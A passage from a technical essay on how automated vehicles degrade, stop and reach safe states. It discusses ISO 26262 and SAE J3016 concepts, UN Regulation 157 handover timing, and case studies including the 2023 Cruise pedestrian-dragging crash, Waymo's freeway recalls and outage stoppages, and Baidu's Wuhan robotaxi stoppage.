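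The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo recalls 3,871 Robotaxis after cars drove into active construction zones* (2026), and followed at least 13 entries into work zones, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). Some vehicles had driven past ramp closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. A second recall in November covered 4,488 vehicles and involved 11 entries into closed lanes, with no final remedy available, according to Hale's *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (2026).

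Waymo's vehicles have a smaller ODD, without freeways, and continue to carry passengers on other streets. This resembles graceful degradation, but the DMV and Waymo imposed the restriction on the whole fleet. The DMV acted six days after the incident on Route 101, whereas a vehicle approaching a closed lane has a few seconds to restrict itself.

To do so, it would have had to recognize the closure. If the software classifies a closed lane as open, nothing triggers the supervisor to leave normal mode. The same problem arises when a camera system does not recognize fog, although these vehicles also have radar and lidar.

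Removing freeways from the ODD makes such an error less dangerous but does not correct it. City streets have construction zones too, though vehicles reach them at lower speeds. But streets also have more pedestrians and cyclists, so moving a trip there from the freeway exchanges some risks for others. Waymo emphasized that the incident on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions, but a vehicle that enters a closed lane could endanger workers on foot, who rely on traffic staying out.

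The fleet also switched back and forth between modes, as a vehicle does when its threshold is badly chosen. Waymo stopped freeway rides in May, resumed them after the first recall, and had to stop again in November. The condition for leaving the restricted mode was evidently too weak. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the DMV acted because vehicles kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective measures.

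The DMV has now set a stricter exit condition. Before its driverless vehicles may return to freeways, Waymo has to show that they cope safely with road works, emergency scenes and similarly difficult situations. Potter reports no timeline for this process. Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists in the vehicles, which lets it collect evidence at less risk.

The amount of evidence Waymo would need depends on the error rate that the DMV would accept. To show with 95% confidence that a vehicle enters fewer than one in 1,000 closures, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without an entry, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. One entry during the tests would raise the number to about 4,700. The closures would also have to resemble those that the fleet encounters later. One in 1,000 might be too many, because if the fleet encountered 500 closures a day, a vehicle could drive into one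 every two days.

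## Deactivation and the safe state

A vehicle that cannot drive safely even with reduced ability has to end its trip. For this case, ISO 26262 lists deactivation to reach and keep a safe state. The method comes from driver assistance, where switching off a faulty function is usually enough because a person is already driving. Without a driver, the vehicle has to complete a maneuver before its driving functions can switch off.

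### Switching off an assistance function

Adaptive cruise control adjusts a car's speed to the vehicle ahead. If its radar fails, the function switches off, a message and a tone alert the driver, and the driver works the pedals again. Ackermann (2023), in *Safe Halt as Fail-safe Concept for Automated Driving Systems*, describes this as the usual pattern in driver assistance, with the human driver as the fallback. It is safe on three premises:

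- A driver is ready to take over at once.
- The driver can control the vehicle without the function.
- The switch-off is reliable, which means that the function stops acting on the vehicle, stays off, and lets the driver know.

Engineers can use hardware to make deactivation reliable. Reschka's 2015 German book chapter, *Sicherheitskonzept für autonome Fahrzeuge*, gives the example of Junior 3, a research car from Stanford University and Volkswagen. Switches connected its driving computer to the actuators. In the fail-safe state they were open, so the computer could not influence the car and the safety driver had control.

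A driver who is ready to take over is harder to guarantee, even in driver assistance. Reschka describes a Mercedes-Benz steering assistant that displayed a warning when drivers took their hands off the wheel, then sounded a tone. If the driver still did nothing, the assistant stopped steering, even though the driver might have been unconscious.

When nobody is driving, the first premise fails completely, and the second doesn't help, because even a controllable vehicle needs someone to control it. Suppose a car 1.9 meters wide is traveling at 30 meters per second in the middle of a lane 3.7 meters wide, on a bend with a radius of 800 meters. If the steering returns to straight ahead, the car drifts outward by *s*²/(2 × 800) meters after *s* meters. It reaches the edge of the lane after 38 meters, or 1.3 seconds.

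A driver who has been reading needs time to take back control. Elektrobit's *The Safe State* (2015), a set of slides from an automotive software supplier, estimates that a system whose driver may look away must keep operating for about 7 to 15 seconds before the driver is back in control. At 30 meters per second, the car travels 210 to 450 meters in that time. For higher levels of automation, the estimate is several minutes.

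Stolte and colleagues point out that a system that must always be active cannot really be silent, because a sudden lack of output also carries information. In a bend, for example, zero steering torque amounts to a command to drive straight on. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* concludes that automated vehicles must remain operational at all times. It expected the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 to help by treating availability as a safety property.

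Other industries have machines that are unsafe to switch off. Reschka mentions robot grippers, which can go on crushing something after their motors stop, and nuclear power plants, whose fuel needs cooling long after the reactor shuts down. An automated vehicle at highway speed is similar to the power plant because its systems must keep working until it reaches a state in which they can be safely switched off.

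### Components, automated driving and the vehicle itself

"Deactivation" can mean switching off a component, switching off automated driving as a whole, or stopping the vehicle. The distinction hardly matters with driver assistance, but in a driverless vehicle the order in which these happen is important.

If the main computer of a robotaxi begins to send erratic steering commands, the system must cut it off immediately so that its commands don't conflict with those of the fallback channel. Automated driving must continue, with the fallback channel steering and braking until the vehicle stops. Some functions must stay on even then. The parking brake must hold the vehicle on a slope, the warning lights must flash, and the vehicle must be able to call for help. Reschka requires this last function for any vehicle that has stopped in a dangerous place.

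Standing still also makes recovery easier. In the Urban Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles that a US defense research agency held in 2007, the team from Braunschweig used the time after an emergency stop to restart faulty components. The organizers could stop any vehicle by remote control. Reschka considers this acceptable only because the race took place on a closed military base, where monitoring vehicles followed the competitors and professionals drove the other cars.

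### Safe state and minimal risk condition

In ISO 26262, a safe state is an operating mode of an item, after a failure, that is "without an unreasonable level of risk". SAE J3016, SAE International's standard for the levels of driving automation, instead uses the term minimal risk condition. This is a stable, stopped condition to which a user or an automated driving system may bring the vehicle "in order to reduce the risk of a crash" when the trip cannot or should not continue. The minimal risk maneuver brings the vehicle to this condition. In 2015, industry experts described it to a UN working group as a procedure that the system performs automatically when the driver does not respond to a request to take over. This description does not fit a robotaxi, which has no driver who could take over.

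| | Safe state (ISO 26262) | Minimal risk condition (SAE J3016) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of comparison | the highest risk that society accepts | the risk of continuing the trip |
| Motion | the vehicle may be moving | the vehicle has stopped |
| Is it safe by definition? | yes | no |

A vehicle can reach a minimal risk condition without reaching a safe state. Suppose that a vehicle with failing sensors has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious crash if it continues its trip, 1 in 5,000 if it stops in its lane, and 1 in 50,000 if it stops on the shoulder. Stopping on the shoulder has the lowest risk, so it is the minimal risk condition. But if society accepts a risk of at most 1 in 100,000, the vehicle on the shoulder is still not in a safe state.

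Reschka calls the German equivalent of "minimal risk condition" misleading for this reason. According to Stolte and colleagues, the 2021 draft of ISO 21448 equated "minimal risk condition" with "safe state", while ISO/TR 4804, a 2020 technical report on automated driving, distinguished them. Stolte and colleagues prefer to distinguish the terms, and leave open how a developer could prove that a particular minimal risk condition is safe.

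The concept of a safe state also applies when nothing has failed, since a vehicle should never pose an unreasonable risk. Reschka therefore wants an automated vehicle to calculate its current risk continuously and compare it with the accepted limit. The calculation would require the probability and severity of injury to everyone involved, for each way the situation might develop. In 2015 he knew of no technical solution. Developers can avoid the calculation by deciding in advance which kinds of stopping place are acceptable.

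### Where and how the vehicle stands

Reschka offers criteria for such a decision. A vehicle on the shoulder or at the edge of the road is in a safe state if it does not block traffic. A vehicle standing in a lane is in a safe state only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The difference in speed between it and other road users is below a maximum, which Reschka leaves for others to define.
- It does not block emergency vehicles or their access routes.
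- A driver on board or a remote operator can remove it quickly.
- A driver on board can secure it, for instance with a warning triangle.

According to Ackermann's summary, Reschka and Markus Maurer add in *Conditions for a safe state of automated road vehicles* that other road users must be able to see the stopped vehicle from far enough away. A driver who approaches at 100 km/h, takes 2 seconds to react and brakes at 5 meters per second squared needs 133 meters to stop. A vehicle stopped 80 meters beyond the crest of a hill would fail this condition even with its warning lights on.

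Whether the same maneuver leads to a safe state therefore depends on the surroundings and on who is in the vehicle:

| Vehicle stopped in a lane | Low speed difference | Emergency route free | Quick removal | Someone to secure it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic jam on a highway, driver on board | yes | only if it leaves a corridor | yes, if the car still drives | yes |
| Fast traffic on a highway, driver on board | no | usually | yes, if the car still drives | yes, at some danger |
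| City street, empty robotaxi | usually | depends on the street | only with a remote operator | no |

If the last column is taken literally, an empty robotaxi can never be in a safe state in a traffic lane. Reschka does not always apply the conditions so strictly. He allows that a driverless car parking itself at up to 30 km/h might reach a safe state simply by stopping. He also notes that a vehicle can hardly set up its own warning triangle, so somebody else has to be responsible for that. A robotaxi company therefore needs staff who can reach the vehicle, in addition to its software.

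### The sequence in UN Regulation No. 157

UN Regulation No. 157 prescribes a fixed sequence for ending an automated trip. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car on highways while the driver may do other things but must remain able to take over. The first version, adopted in 2020, allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. A 2022 amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h and permitted automatic lane changes.

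When the system can no longer continue, it issues a transition demand, a request for the driver to take over, and keeps driving in the meantime. If the driver does not respond, the minimal risk maneuver can begin no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand starts. The car switches on its hazard warning lights as the maneuver begins, then brakes to a standstill unless the driver takes over first. The target deceleration is no more than 4 meters per second squared. After a severe failure of the system or the vehicle, the maneuver may begin immediately and the car may brake harder.

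The distances grow quickly with speed (all figures are rounded):

| Speed | Distance in 10 s | Braking distance at 4 m/s² | Total distance | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m | 14 s |
| 100 km/h | 278 m | 96 m | 374 m | 17 s |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m | 19 s |

At 130 km/h, the car drives itself for more than half a kilometer after the system determines that it cannot continue. This works well for events the system can predict. If the highway ends in 2 kilometers, the system can issue the takeover demand early enough for the car to stop before that point, as the regulation requires.

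After a sudden fault, the 10 seconds help only if the rest of the system can still drive. A camera network that has started to miss vehicles would control the car for another 361 meters. The exception for severe failures is meant for such cases, but the system can use it only if it detects the failure and recognizes it as severe.

The waiting time also falls within Elektrobit's rough range of 7 to 15 seconds. If that range is realistic, some attentive but slow drivers will take the wheel after the car has started braking. The handover therefore has to work during the maneuver as well as before it.

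Regulation No. 157 does not apply to driverless vehicles, but other laws already require them to have a technical fallback. Ackermann cites Germany's act on autonomous driving and EU Regulation 2019/2144, under which an automated vehicle must be able to stay in a safe state and stop in a minimal risk condition when it reaches its limits or develops a fault. The UN's forum for vehicle rules has also drafted a regulation and a parallel global technical regulation for automated driving systems in general, and planned to vote on them in June 2026. The drafts rely less on figures such as the 10 seconds and more on a safety case, in which the manufacturer argues from evidence that its particular system is safe. They also provide for audits of the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring of vehicles in use.

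### What must keep working for a stop

Even the simplest stop needs electrical power, brakes and some means of steering. Steering is needed even on a straight road, because a small error in direction can take the car out of its lane before it stops. If a car with 0.9 meters of space on each side is pointed 1 degree off course when it starts braking from 130 km/h, it drifts sideways by about 1.7 centimeters per meter. It would leave its lane after 52 meters, but it needs 163 meters to stop.

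How much of each function must keep working after a failure depends on where the vehicle will stop. Herold, Liebler and Winner make this point about steering, where the backup may need full performance or only part of it, depending on what counts as the safe state on a given type of road and how the vehicle gets there. A backup motor that can hold a car in a gentle highway curve may be too weak for a sharp turn into a parking lot.

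Most of the emergency stop systems in Ackermann's survey assume that the brakes and steering still respond to commands. One exception prepares for a complete loss of electrical power. During normal driving, this system calculates the brake pressure that would suit the current situation and holds it in reserve. If the power fails, the stored pressure brakes the vehicle without further calculation, but the system cannot adjust the braking if the situation changes during the stop.

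Some sensing is therefore desirable too, though a stop needs less of it than normal driving does. To brake in its lane, the vehicle has to follow the lane and detect obstacles ahead, but it does not have to distinguish a pedestrian from a traffic sign, understand traffic lights or choose a route. A programmed radar or lidar detector can provide much of the sensing this requires.

### The design of a stop-only fallback channel

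A fallback channel that only has to stop the vehicle can be much simpler than a second complete ADS. It needs a path computed before the main channel fails, so the main software can compute and store an emergency path in every planning cycle. In one design that Ackermann describes, the planner uses the emergency path from the previous cycle whenever it cannot find a new one.

A stored path becomes outdated quickly because other road users keep moving. If another vehicle can brake or accelerate at up to 4 meters per second squared, its position after *t* seconds can differ by up to ½ × 4 × *t*² meters from where it would be at constant speed. This is 2 meters after one second, 18 meters after three and 162 meters after nine, about the time a stop from 130 km/h takes. Some planners therefore assume the worst behavior from every vehicle they last detected. This makes a short stop safer, but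 it rules out a longer drive to a better place, because after a few seconds almost any position ahead might be occupied.

Safe Halt is an emergency stop function in which the main software supplies the path and a separate channel checks it for obstacles. Safe Halt updates its information during the maneuver. According to Ackermann, it differs from the other designs in the survey mainly in its consistently modular structure, but also in its independent sensing. The other designs use the main perception system or its last results, so a fault in perception affects them too.

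The emergency path sets maximum speeds but no times, so the channel may drive more slowly than planned at any point. Suppose the vehicle is traveling at 20 meters per second and the stored path ends after 100 meters. Braking at 2 meters per second squared stops the vehicle at the end of the path. If the channel's own sensors then detect an object on the path 55 meters ahead, the channel can stop the vehicle after 50 meters by braking at 4 meters per second squared. It cannot steer around the object because it has no other path.

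This division of work keeps the fallback channel simple, but the path still comes from the main software. The channel checks that path for obstacles but does not check whether the destination is safe. If the main software mistakes a tram track for a shoulder, the path will lead onto the track. The independent sensors will find no obstacles there, and Safe Halt will stop the vehicle on the track.

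Ackermann set out to show that Safe Halt makes an ADS fail-safe, meaning that the system abandons the trip but keeps the vehicle in a safe state. The prototype channel met its specified requirements, and the concept covered a large share of the fault combinations Ackermann considered. Ackermann still recommends validation in public traffic, which would have to show whether real failures resemble those combinations.

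Another architecture in the survey has two planners. The backup planner must keep working after a fault, while the main planner only has to be fail-silent, meaning that it produces no output when it fails. The architecture's developers conclude that the main planner may therefore use neural networks. But a neural network can fail by producing a dangerous path, such as one through a pedestrian, so their conclusion holds only if a monitor detects and blocks such a path before the backup takes over.

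### Lane, shoulder or a chosen place

As early as 1998, a German research project assigned stopping places according to the level of damage. The table below gives its list of codes, as reproduced by Reschka, with an added last column showing what has to work for each action.

| Code | Action | What must still work |
|---|---|---|
| F2 | Return to the service station at reduced speed | nearly the whole driving task |
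| F3 | Stop in the next available parking lot | perception on all sides, route planning, steering, brakes |
| F4 | Stop at the roadside at once without endangering others | perception ahead, beside and behind, steering, brakes |
| F5 | Brake to a standstill under control, steering if possible | brakes, preferably steering and perception ahead |
| F6 | Stop immediately with the brakes | brakes |

The vehicle can reach the better stopping places only if it is still in fairly good condition. Ackermann objects that the 1998 publication does not explain how to build a fallback that can perform all these maneuvers.

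Meyna, Heinrich and colleagues reach a similar ranking in *Risikobewertung unterschiedlicher Umsetzungsszenarien des Überführens eines automatisch gesteuerten Fahrzeugs*, a study for Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute. They define the minimal risk condition as a standstill at a safe place and divide the loss of function into four classes. A vehicle with a low or moderate loss can change lanes toward the shoulder, but they consider it imperative that one with a great or very great loss stop in its own lane. By their definition, a badly damaged vehicle on a busy highway may therefore be unable to reach a minimal risk condition.

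One analysis breaks each lane change down into traffic flow, a feasibility check, unexpected events and the decision itself, and combines these with Boolean logic so that developers can assign probabilities to them. The feasibility check is particularly difficult because the vehicle may have to repeat it several times in the limited time its condition allows. In a hypothetical example, a vehicle that has a 95% chance of completing each lane change has a 0.95³ ≈ 86% chance of crossing three lanes. If damaged sensors reduce the chance for each lane change to 80%, the chance of crossing all three lanes falls to 51%. Even this is optimistic if a single defective rear sensor caused the reduction, since the same defect would affect all three lane changes. A failed lane change does not necessarily cause a crash, but it can leave the vehicle stopped in a middle lane.

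Driving to a better place also takes time, during which a crash can occur. Ackermann cites earlier work by Leonhardt that counts the risk of the maneuver as well as that of the final position. Suppose that stopping in the lane carries a risk of 1 unit for the maneuver and 10 for every minute of standing there, while stopping on the shoulder carries 20 for the maneuver and 1 per minute. After *T* minutes, the two totals are equal if:

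1 + 10*T* = 20 + *T*

This gives *T* = 2.1 minutes. If a driver can move the car within that time, stopping in the lane is better in this example; otherwise, driving to the shoulder is. If failing perception raises the risk of the drive to the shoulder from 20 to 60, *T* rises to 6.6 minutes. Reschka's condition about quick removal is therefore important, and a robotaxi whose helpers need half an hour has more reason to leave the lane than a car with a driver.

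Under German liability law, stopping in a lane normally involves a higher operational risk than stopping on the shoulder, according to the legal part of the study by Meyna and colleagues. The registered keeper is liable for this risk, which in both cases usually ends only when somebody has secured the scene. According to the study, fewer limitations are acceptable in the stopping function of a highly automated car than in an emergency assistant for a human driver, because the assistant makes ordinary driving safer, whereas the stopping function has to compensate for a danger that automation creates by allowing the driver to stop paying attention.

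The three kinds of place depend on learned perception to different degrees:

| Place | Task of perception | Dependence on learned components |
|---|---|---|
| Own lane | find the lane and obstacles ahead | low, if radar or lidar detects obstacles and a stored path gives the lane |
| Shoulder | also find gaps in traffic, the edge of the road, and people or vehicles on the shoulder | moderate to high |
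| Chosen safe place | also handle intersections, pedestrians and parking rules on the way | high |

A vehicle that drives to a parking lot after its camera network fails has to rely on that network for several more minutes. Developers can reduce this dependence by having the main software choose a stopping place while perception still works. A map can mark emergency bays, and the vehicle can store a path to the nearest one. After a failure, the remaining sensors only have to check whether the path and the bay are free.

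The distance to the next bay limits this approach. If emergency operation is limited to 60 seconds, a vehicle that slows to 15 meters per second can travel 900 meters. Where bays are 2 kilometers apart, it will reach one in fewer than half of cases, so it needs a second stored path that ends on the shoulder or in its own lane.

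## When stopping creates a new hazard

Whether a stationary vehicle is safe depends on what is around and under it. In October 2023, a robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her along the street while moving to what its software treated as a better place to stop. In 2025 and 2026, robotaxis stopped in large numbers in San Francisco and Wuhan, blocking streets and stranding passengers.

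### The Cruise crash of October 2, 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless robotaxis in San Francisco. After the crash, it hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators and hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. Cruise (2024) released both reports, and *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines their timelines.

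A robotaxi without passengers and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side when their light turned green. A woman was crossing the far side of the intersection against the signal. She passed through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

| Time from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 s | The woman enters the crosswalk; the robotaxi is traveling at 9 km/h |
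| −5.3 s | She leaves the robotaxi's lane; the robotaxi has accelerated to 22 km/h |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h without braking |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 6.5 meters ahead of it |
| −0.25 s | The robotaxi's software commands braking and steering |
| 0 s | The robotaxi hits her at 30 km/h, and a front wheel then runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The robotaxi comes to a stop |
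| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over, with the woman underneath |
| within 5 s | Remote assistants in Arizona connect to the car |
| 5.8 s | A monitor detects a mismatch between the wheels |
| 8.8 s | The robotaxi stops for good, about 6 meters further on |

Exponent relied on data from Cruise, and Cruise blacked out parts of the published analysis. Koopman therefore advises readers to assume that the reports present the company as favorably as possible. This caution matters most for claims used to excuse the robotaxi's behavior.

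Exponent claims that the first impact may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's collision. This fits poorly with its calculation that braking 0.78 seconds before the impact would have prevented it. The Nissan hit the woman more than two seconds before that point, when the robotaxi was doing 28 km/h and was roughly 23 meters from the point of impact. It would have needed about 14 meters to stop if it took a full second to react and then braked at 5 meters per second squared. The software had computed crossing paths for the Nissan and the woman, but it checked only whether either would get in the robotaxi's way. Exponent's claim about human drivers is more plausible, since they typically need 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night.

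### A correct maneuver for the wrong collision

After a collision, Cruise's software chose between pulling over and staying put. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the choice depended on who else was involved, which part of the car was hit and how severe the collision seemed. In this case, the car should have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was.

The software determined the point of impact from where it had tracked the woman just before contact. She was so low and so close to the bumper that the car's body hid most of her from the lidars, which could measure only one raised leg, bent toward the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car, recorded a side impact and selected a milder response, a stop in the outermost lane.

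The car was already in the outermost lane, so even this response should not have required it to move. But the car's map mislabeled the edge of the lane, and the software did not accept the spot as a stopping place. Exponent calls the side-impact judgment the root cause of the movement and the map error a contributing factor. If either the judgment or the map had been right, the car would probably have stayed where it was.

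The car pulled over as designed. Leaving the flow of traffic is a sensible response when another vehicle has scraped the car from the side. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash, and Koopman takes this as a reason to look beyond defects to functional insufficiencies, the subject of ISO 21448.

A cautious rule about object type did not help either. The software had trouble recognizing the woman as a pedestrian once the Nissan had hit her, but after a collision it treated everything except motor vehicles and other large objects as a vulnerable road user. This rule, which resembles Salay and Czarnecki's fallback of treating uncertain objects as pedestrians, worked as intended. But the software got her position wrong, and it had no equally cautious rule for position, such as assuming that a person it can no longer locate may be under the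 car.

The available information was enough to support that assumption. The software began tracking the woman 38 seconds before the impact and lost her only after the Nissan hit her a few feet away. A side camera recorded her feet and lower legs from the impact to the final stop, and the software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. Koopman argues that after a collision, a vehicle should not move until it is clear where every vulnerable road user is, including anyone who might be underneath.

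A much simpler check, a wheel-speed monitor, ended the dragging. It detected that the left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others and put the car into a degraded state, which made the car stop. Without this, the car might have continued for up to 30 meters. The perception error did not affect the monitor because comparing four wheel speeds required no information about pedestrians. But the monitor was slow, because the mismatch had to build up for 4 seconds. Exponent says the degraded state triggered an "immediate stop", whereas Koopman points out that this mode slows the car gradually. The car took another 3 seconds to stop.

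### Waiting for help after a collision

The car stood still for only a twentieth of a second before it began to pull over. The remote assistants received video and sound from the car, but they connected after the pullover had begun. Koopman recommends that cars wait briefly for remote assistance after any detected collision, and suggests that Cruise may have designed the quick pullover in response to public criticism of robotaxis that had blocked traffic.

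In this crash, waiting 10 or 20 seconds would have inconvenienced other drivers very little. The assistants would still have had to interpret the situation correctly, and the evidence on whether they would have is mixed. One of them later described seeing the woman on the hood and hearing "the bumps", but Cruise's incident team first rated the event a minor collision, based on what remote assistance had told it. There is no sign that anyone at Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services. A bystander did about two minutes after the impact, and when responders arrived, they had to ask the assistants to keep the car still.

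The woman suffered multiple traumatic injuries. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) cites a news report that Cruise paid her more than $8 million. California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023, and accused the company of failing to disclose the dragging.

In November Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems. The company stated that with the update, the car would have remained stationary on October 2. It estimated that the old software could cause a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, once every 10 to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over 5 million miles in total. The chance of at least one such crash in 5 million miles would be 39% at a rate of one per 10 million miles, and 5% at one per 100 million. The October 2 crash therefore fits the pessimistic end of the range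 better.

### How remote assistance works and how it overloads

Robotaxi companies differ in how much their remote staff can do. At Waymo, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), "fleet response" agents answer queries that the driving software sends in particular situations. One agent can serve many vehicles this way, as long as they do not all send queries at once.

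On Saturday, December 20, 2025, a power failure in San Francisco affected up to 130,000 customers and darkened traffic lights at major intersections. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

The cars read the dark signals correctly. Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes asks an agent to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and the delayed answers added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused its service, directed the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

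An outage can quickly overload such a system. Suppose, as an invented example, that a fleet has 1,000 cars and 10 agents, each request takes an agent 30 seconds, and a car stands still until it gets an answer. The agents can then handle 20 requests a minute. Normally, each car sends one request every two hours of driving, or about 8 a minute across the fleet. During an outage, each car sends one every 10 minutes of driving. If all 1,000 cars kept moving, they would send 100 requests a minute, five times what the agents can handle.

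A waiting car sends no new requests, so the queue stops growing when requests arrive only as fast as the agents answer them. At 20 answers a minute, the agents need 50 minutes to get through the whole fleet, so each car drives for 10 minutes and then waits for 40.

| Situation | Agents | Driving time between requests | Time stopped per request | Cars stopped at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 10 | 2 hours | about 30 s | 4 |
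| Outage | 10 | 10 minutes | 40 minutes | 800 |
| Outage, twice as many agents | 20 | 10 minutes | 15 minutes | 600 |
| Outage, fewer requests | 10 | 1 hour | less than 1 minute | about 10 |

Doubling the staff still leaves 600 cars stopped, and the company would need almost 50 agents to clear the queue. Having the cars request confirmation less often works much better, and Waymo chose this approach. It had introduced the requests as a precaution early in its deployment. After the outage, it began giving its cars information about regional power failures so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively".

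It is hard to estimate from outside how much this correction reduces safety, because Waymo does not report how often an agent's answer differed from what the software would have done. Each confirmation request gives a person the chance to catch a mistake, such as an overlooked car entering from the side. If agents almost always agreed with the software, little is lost. Otherwise, the company has reduced street blockages but added some risk at intersections.

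The staffing problem resembles that of common errors in redundant channels. Ten agents are plenty if cars need help independently of each other, but a single power failure can make hundreds of cars need help at the same moment. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out cellular networks, as well as traffic signals. Without a cellular connection, a car may be unable to reach an agent, however many are on duty.

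A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis, so freeing one could require moving another first. Agents who handle each car as a separate case may release a car that is still blocked.

Koopman's advice to wait for an agent after a collision therefore works only if cars that have collided go to the front of the queue. In the example, an agent becomes free every 3 seconds on average even at the height of the outage, so a car that has hit something would hardly wait. If the car cannot connect at all, it should stay where it is, and firefighters need a way to move it by hand.

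### The stoppage in Wuhan

On the evening of March 31, 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped on roads across Wuhan. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m. (Financial News, 2026). A traffic police officer put the number of stopped cars at 100 or more in a video cited by GDN Online, while S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses* refers only to "dozens".

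The cause is uncertain. Police gave a system malfunction as their preliminary finding, which explains little. EVMagz reported that Apollo Go's customer service blamed "network abnormalities", but Baidu had not issued an official explanation by then. If the cars stopped because they had lost contact with a server, each one may have behaved as designed. Like a shared training set, a connection that every car depends on is a common cause of failure, and losing it can stop the whole fleet.

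Some cars stopped on elevated highways. Stopping there violates most of Reschka's conditions for a safe state in a traffic lane, because the other vehicles are fast and nobody on board can move or secure the car. The doors opened, but many passengers thought it too dangerous to step out into moving traffic. The Star's *Wuhan police* (2026) describes how some filmed their unanswered calls to customer service. Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (2026) reports that passengers were stranded for hours and that online videos showed other vehicles had hit some of the stopped cars from behind. Police reported no injuries.

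In response to the scale of the outage, China suspended new licenses for driverless vehicles and required local governments to tighten their safety reviews, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). The suspension also affected Baidu's competitors Pony AI and WeRide, whose cars had not stopped.

### Empty batteries on July 4, 2026

After the Independence Day fireworks in San Francisco, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic in the Presidio park. Some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Trock's *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (2026) reports that cars stood still for up to 20 minutes at a time and that Waymo's staff and the fire department needed several hours to clear them. Nobody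 was hurt. Waymo said that congestion had disrupted its operations. Since only some of the stranded cars lost power, the jam was probably the main cause and the empty batteries made it worse.

Unlike a missed pedestrian, a low battery is easy to detect, but it is hard to act on early enough. Suppose a car uses 4 kilowatts while standing, for its computers, sensors and air conditioning, and needs 2 kilowatt-hours to drive to its depot. With 10 kilowatt-hours left, it can stand for two hours and still reach the depot. If a traffic jam holds it for three hours, it needs 12 kilowatt-hours just to stand, so its battery runs out in its lane before the jam clears. It would have needed 14 kilowatt-hours on entering the jam to wait that long and then reach the depot. Once other cars surround it, it can neither leave for the depot nor pull over, so a lower speed or a minimal risk maneuver no longer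 helps.

The decision therefore has to come before the car enters the crowded area. This is possible for a fireworks display because the company knows the date and place in advance. It can require a higher battery charge for trips to the area that evening, or keep its cars out altogether, which temporarily reduces their operational design domain. For a jam after an earthquake, only a permanent battery reserve would help, and the cars would have to charge more often to maintain it.

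San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie contacted the state about Waymo cars' role in the gridlock and what could be done about it, according to Barmann (2026) in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*.

### Should stopping be the default?

Stopping removes a car's kinetic energy, which grows with the square of its speed, so the car can no longer run into anyone. Stopping also requires less of a damaged system than any other maneuver and gives people time to help.

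The energy argument applies to collisions with stationary or slow-moving objects. The severity of a rear-end collision depends on the difference in speed between the two vehicles. In traffic moving at 100 km/h, this difference is 20 km/h for a car travelling at 80 km/h and 100 km/h for a stopped car. If the driver behind does not brake, the fivefold difference in relative speed means that 25 times as much energy deforms the two cars. On a street where everyone drives at 30 km/h, a stopped car creates a much smaller danger of this kind.

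Low speed also did not protect the woman under the Cruise car. The car never exceeded about 12 km/h during the pullover. At that speed, it had roughly a sixth of the energy it had at the first impact. Koopman has no doubt that the pullover made her injuries much worse. Braking harder or driving more slowly reduces the harm of a new collision, but a person already trapped under the car is safe only if it does not move.

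There is little evidence on how often other drivers hit stopped robotaxis. The videos from Wuhan show that it happens, but to calculate a rate, companies would have to publish how often their cars stop in traffic lanes, how long they stay there and how fast the surrounding traffic is moving. Without these figures, it is impossible to say whether pulling over with damaged sensors is more or less dangerous than stopping in the lane.

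The evidence that stopped cars obstruct emergency services is better, though it also consists of incidents rather than rates. Koopman mentions many cases involving Cruise before the 2023 crash. In July 2026 NHTSA warned robotaxi companies to stop blocking first responders and wanted changes by the end of the month, according to KPRC AM 950's *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies* (2026). Blocking an ambulance can lead to a death, but crash statistics would not include it because the stopped car hit nobody.

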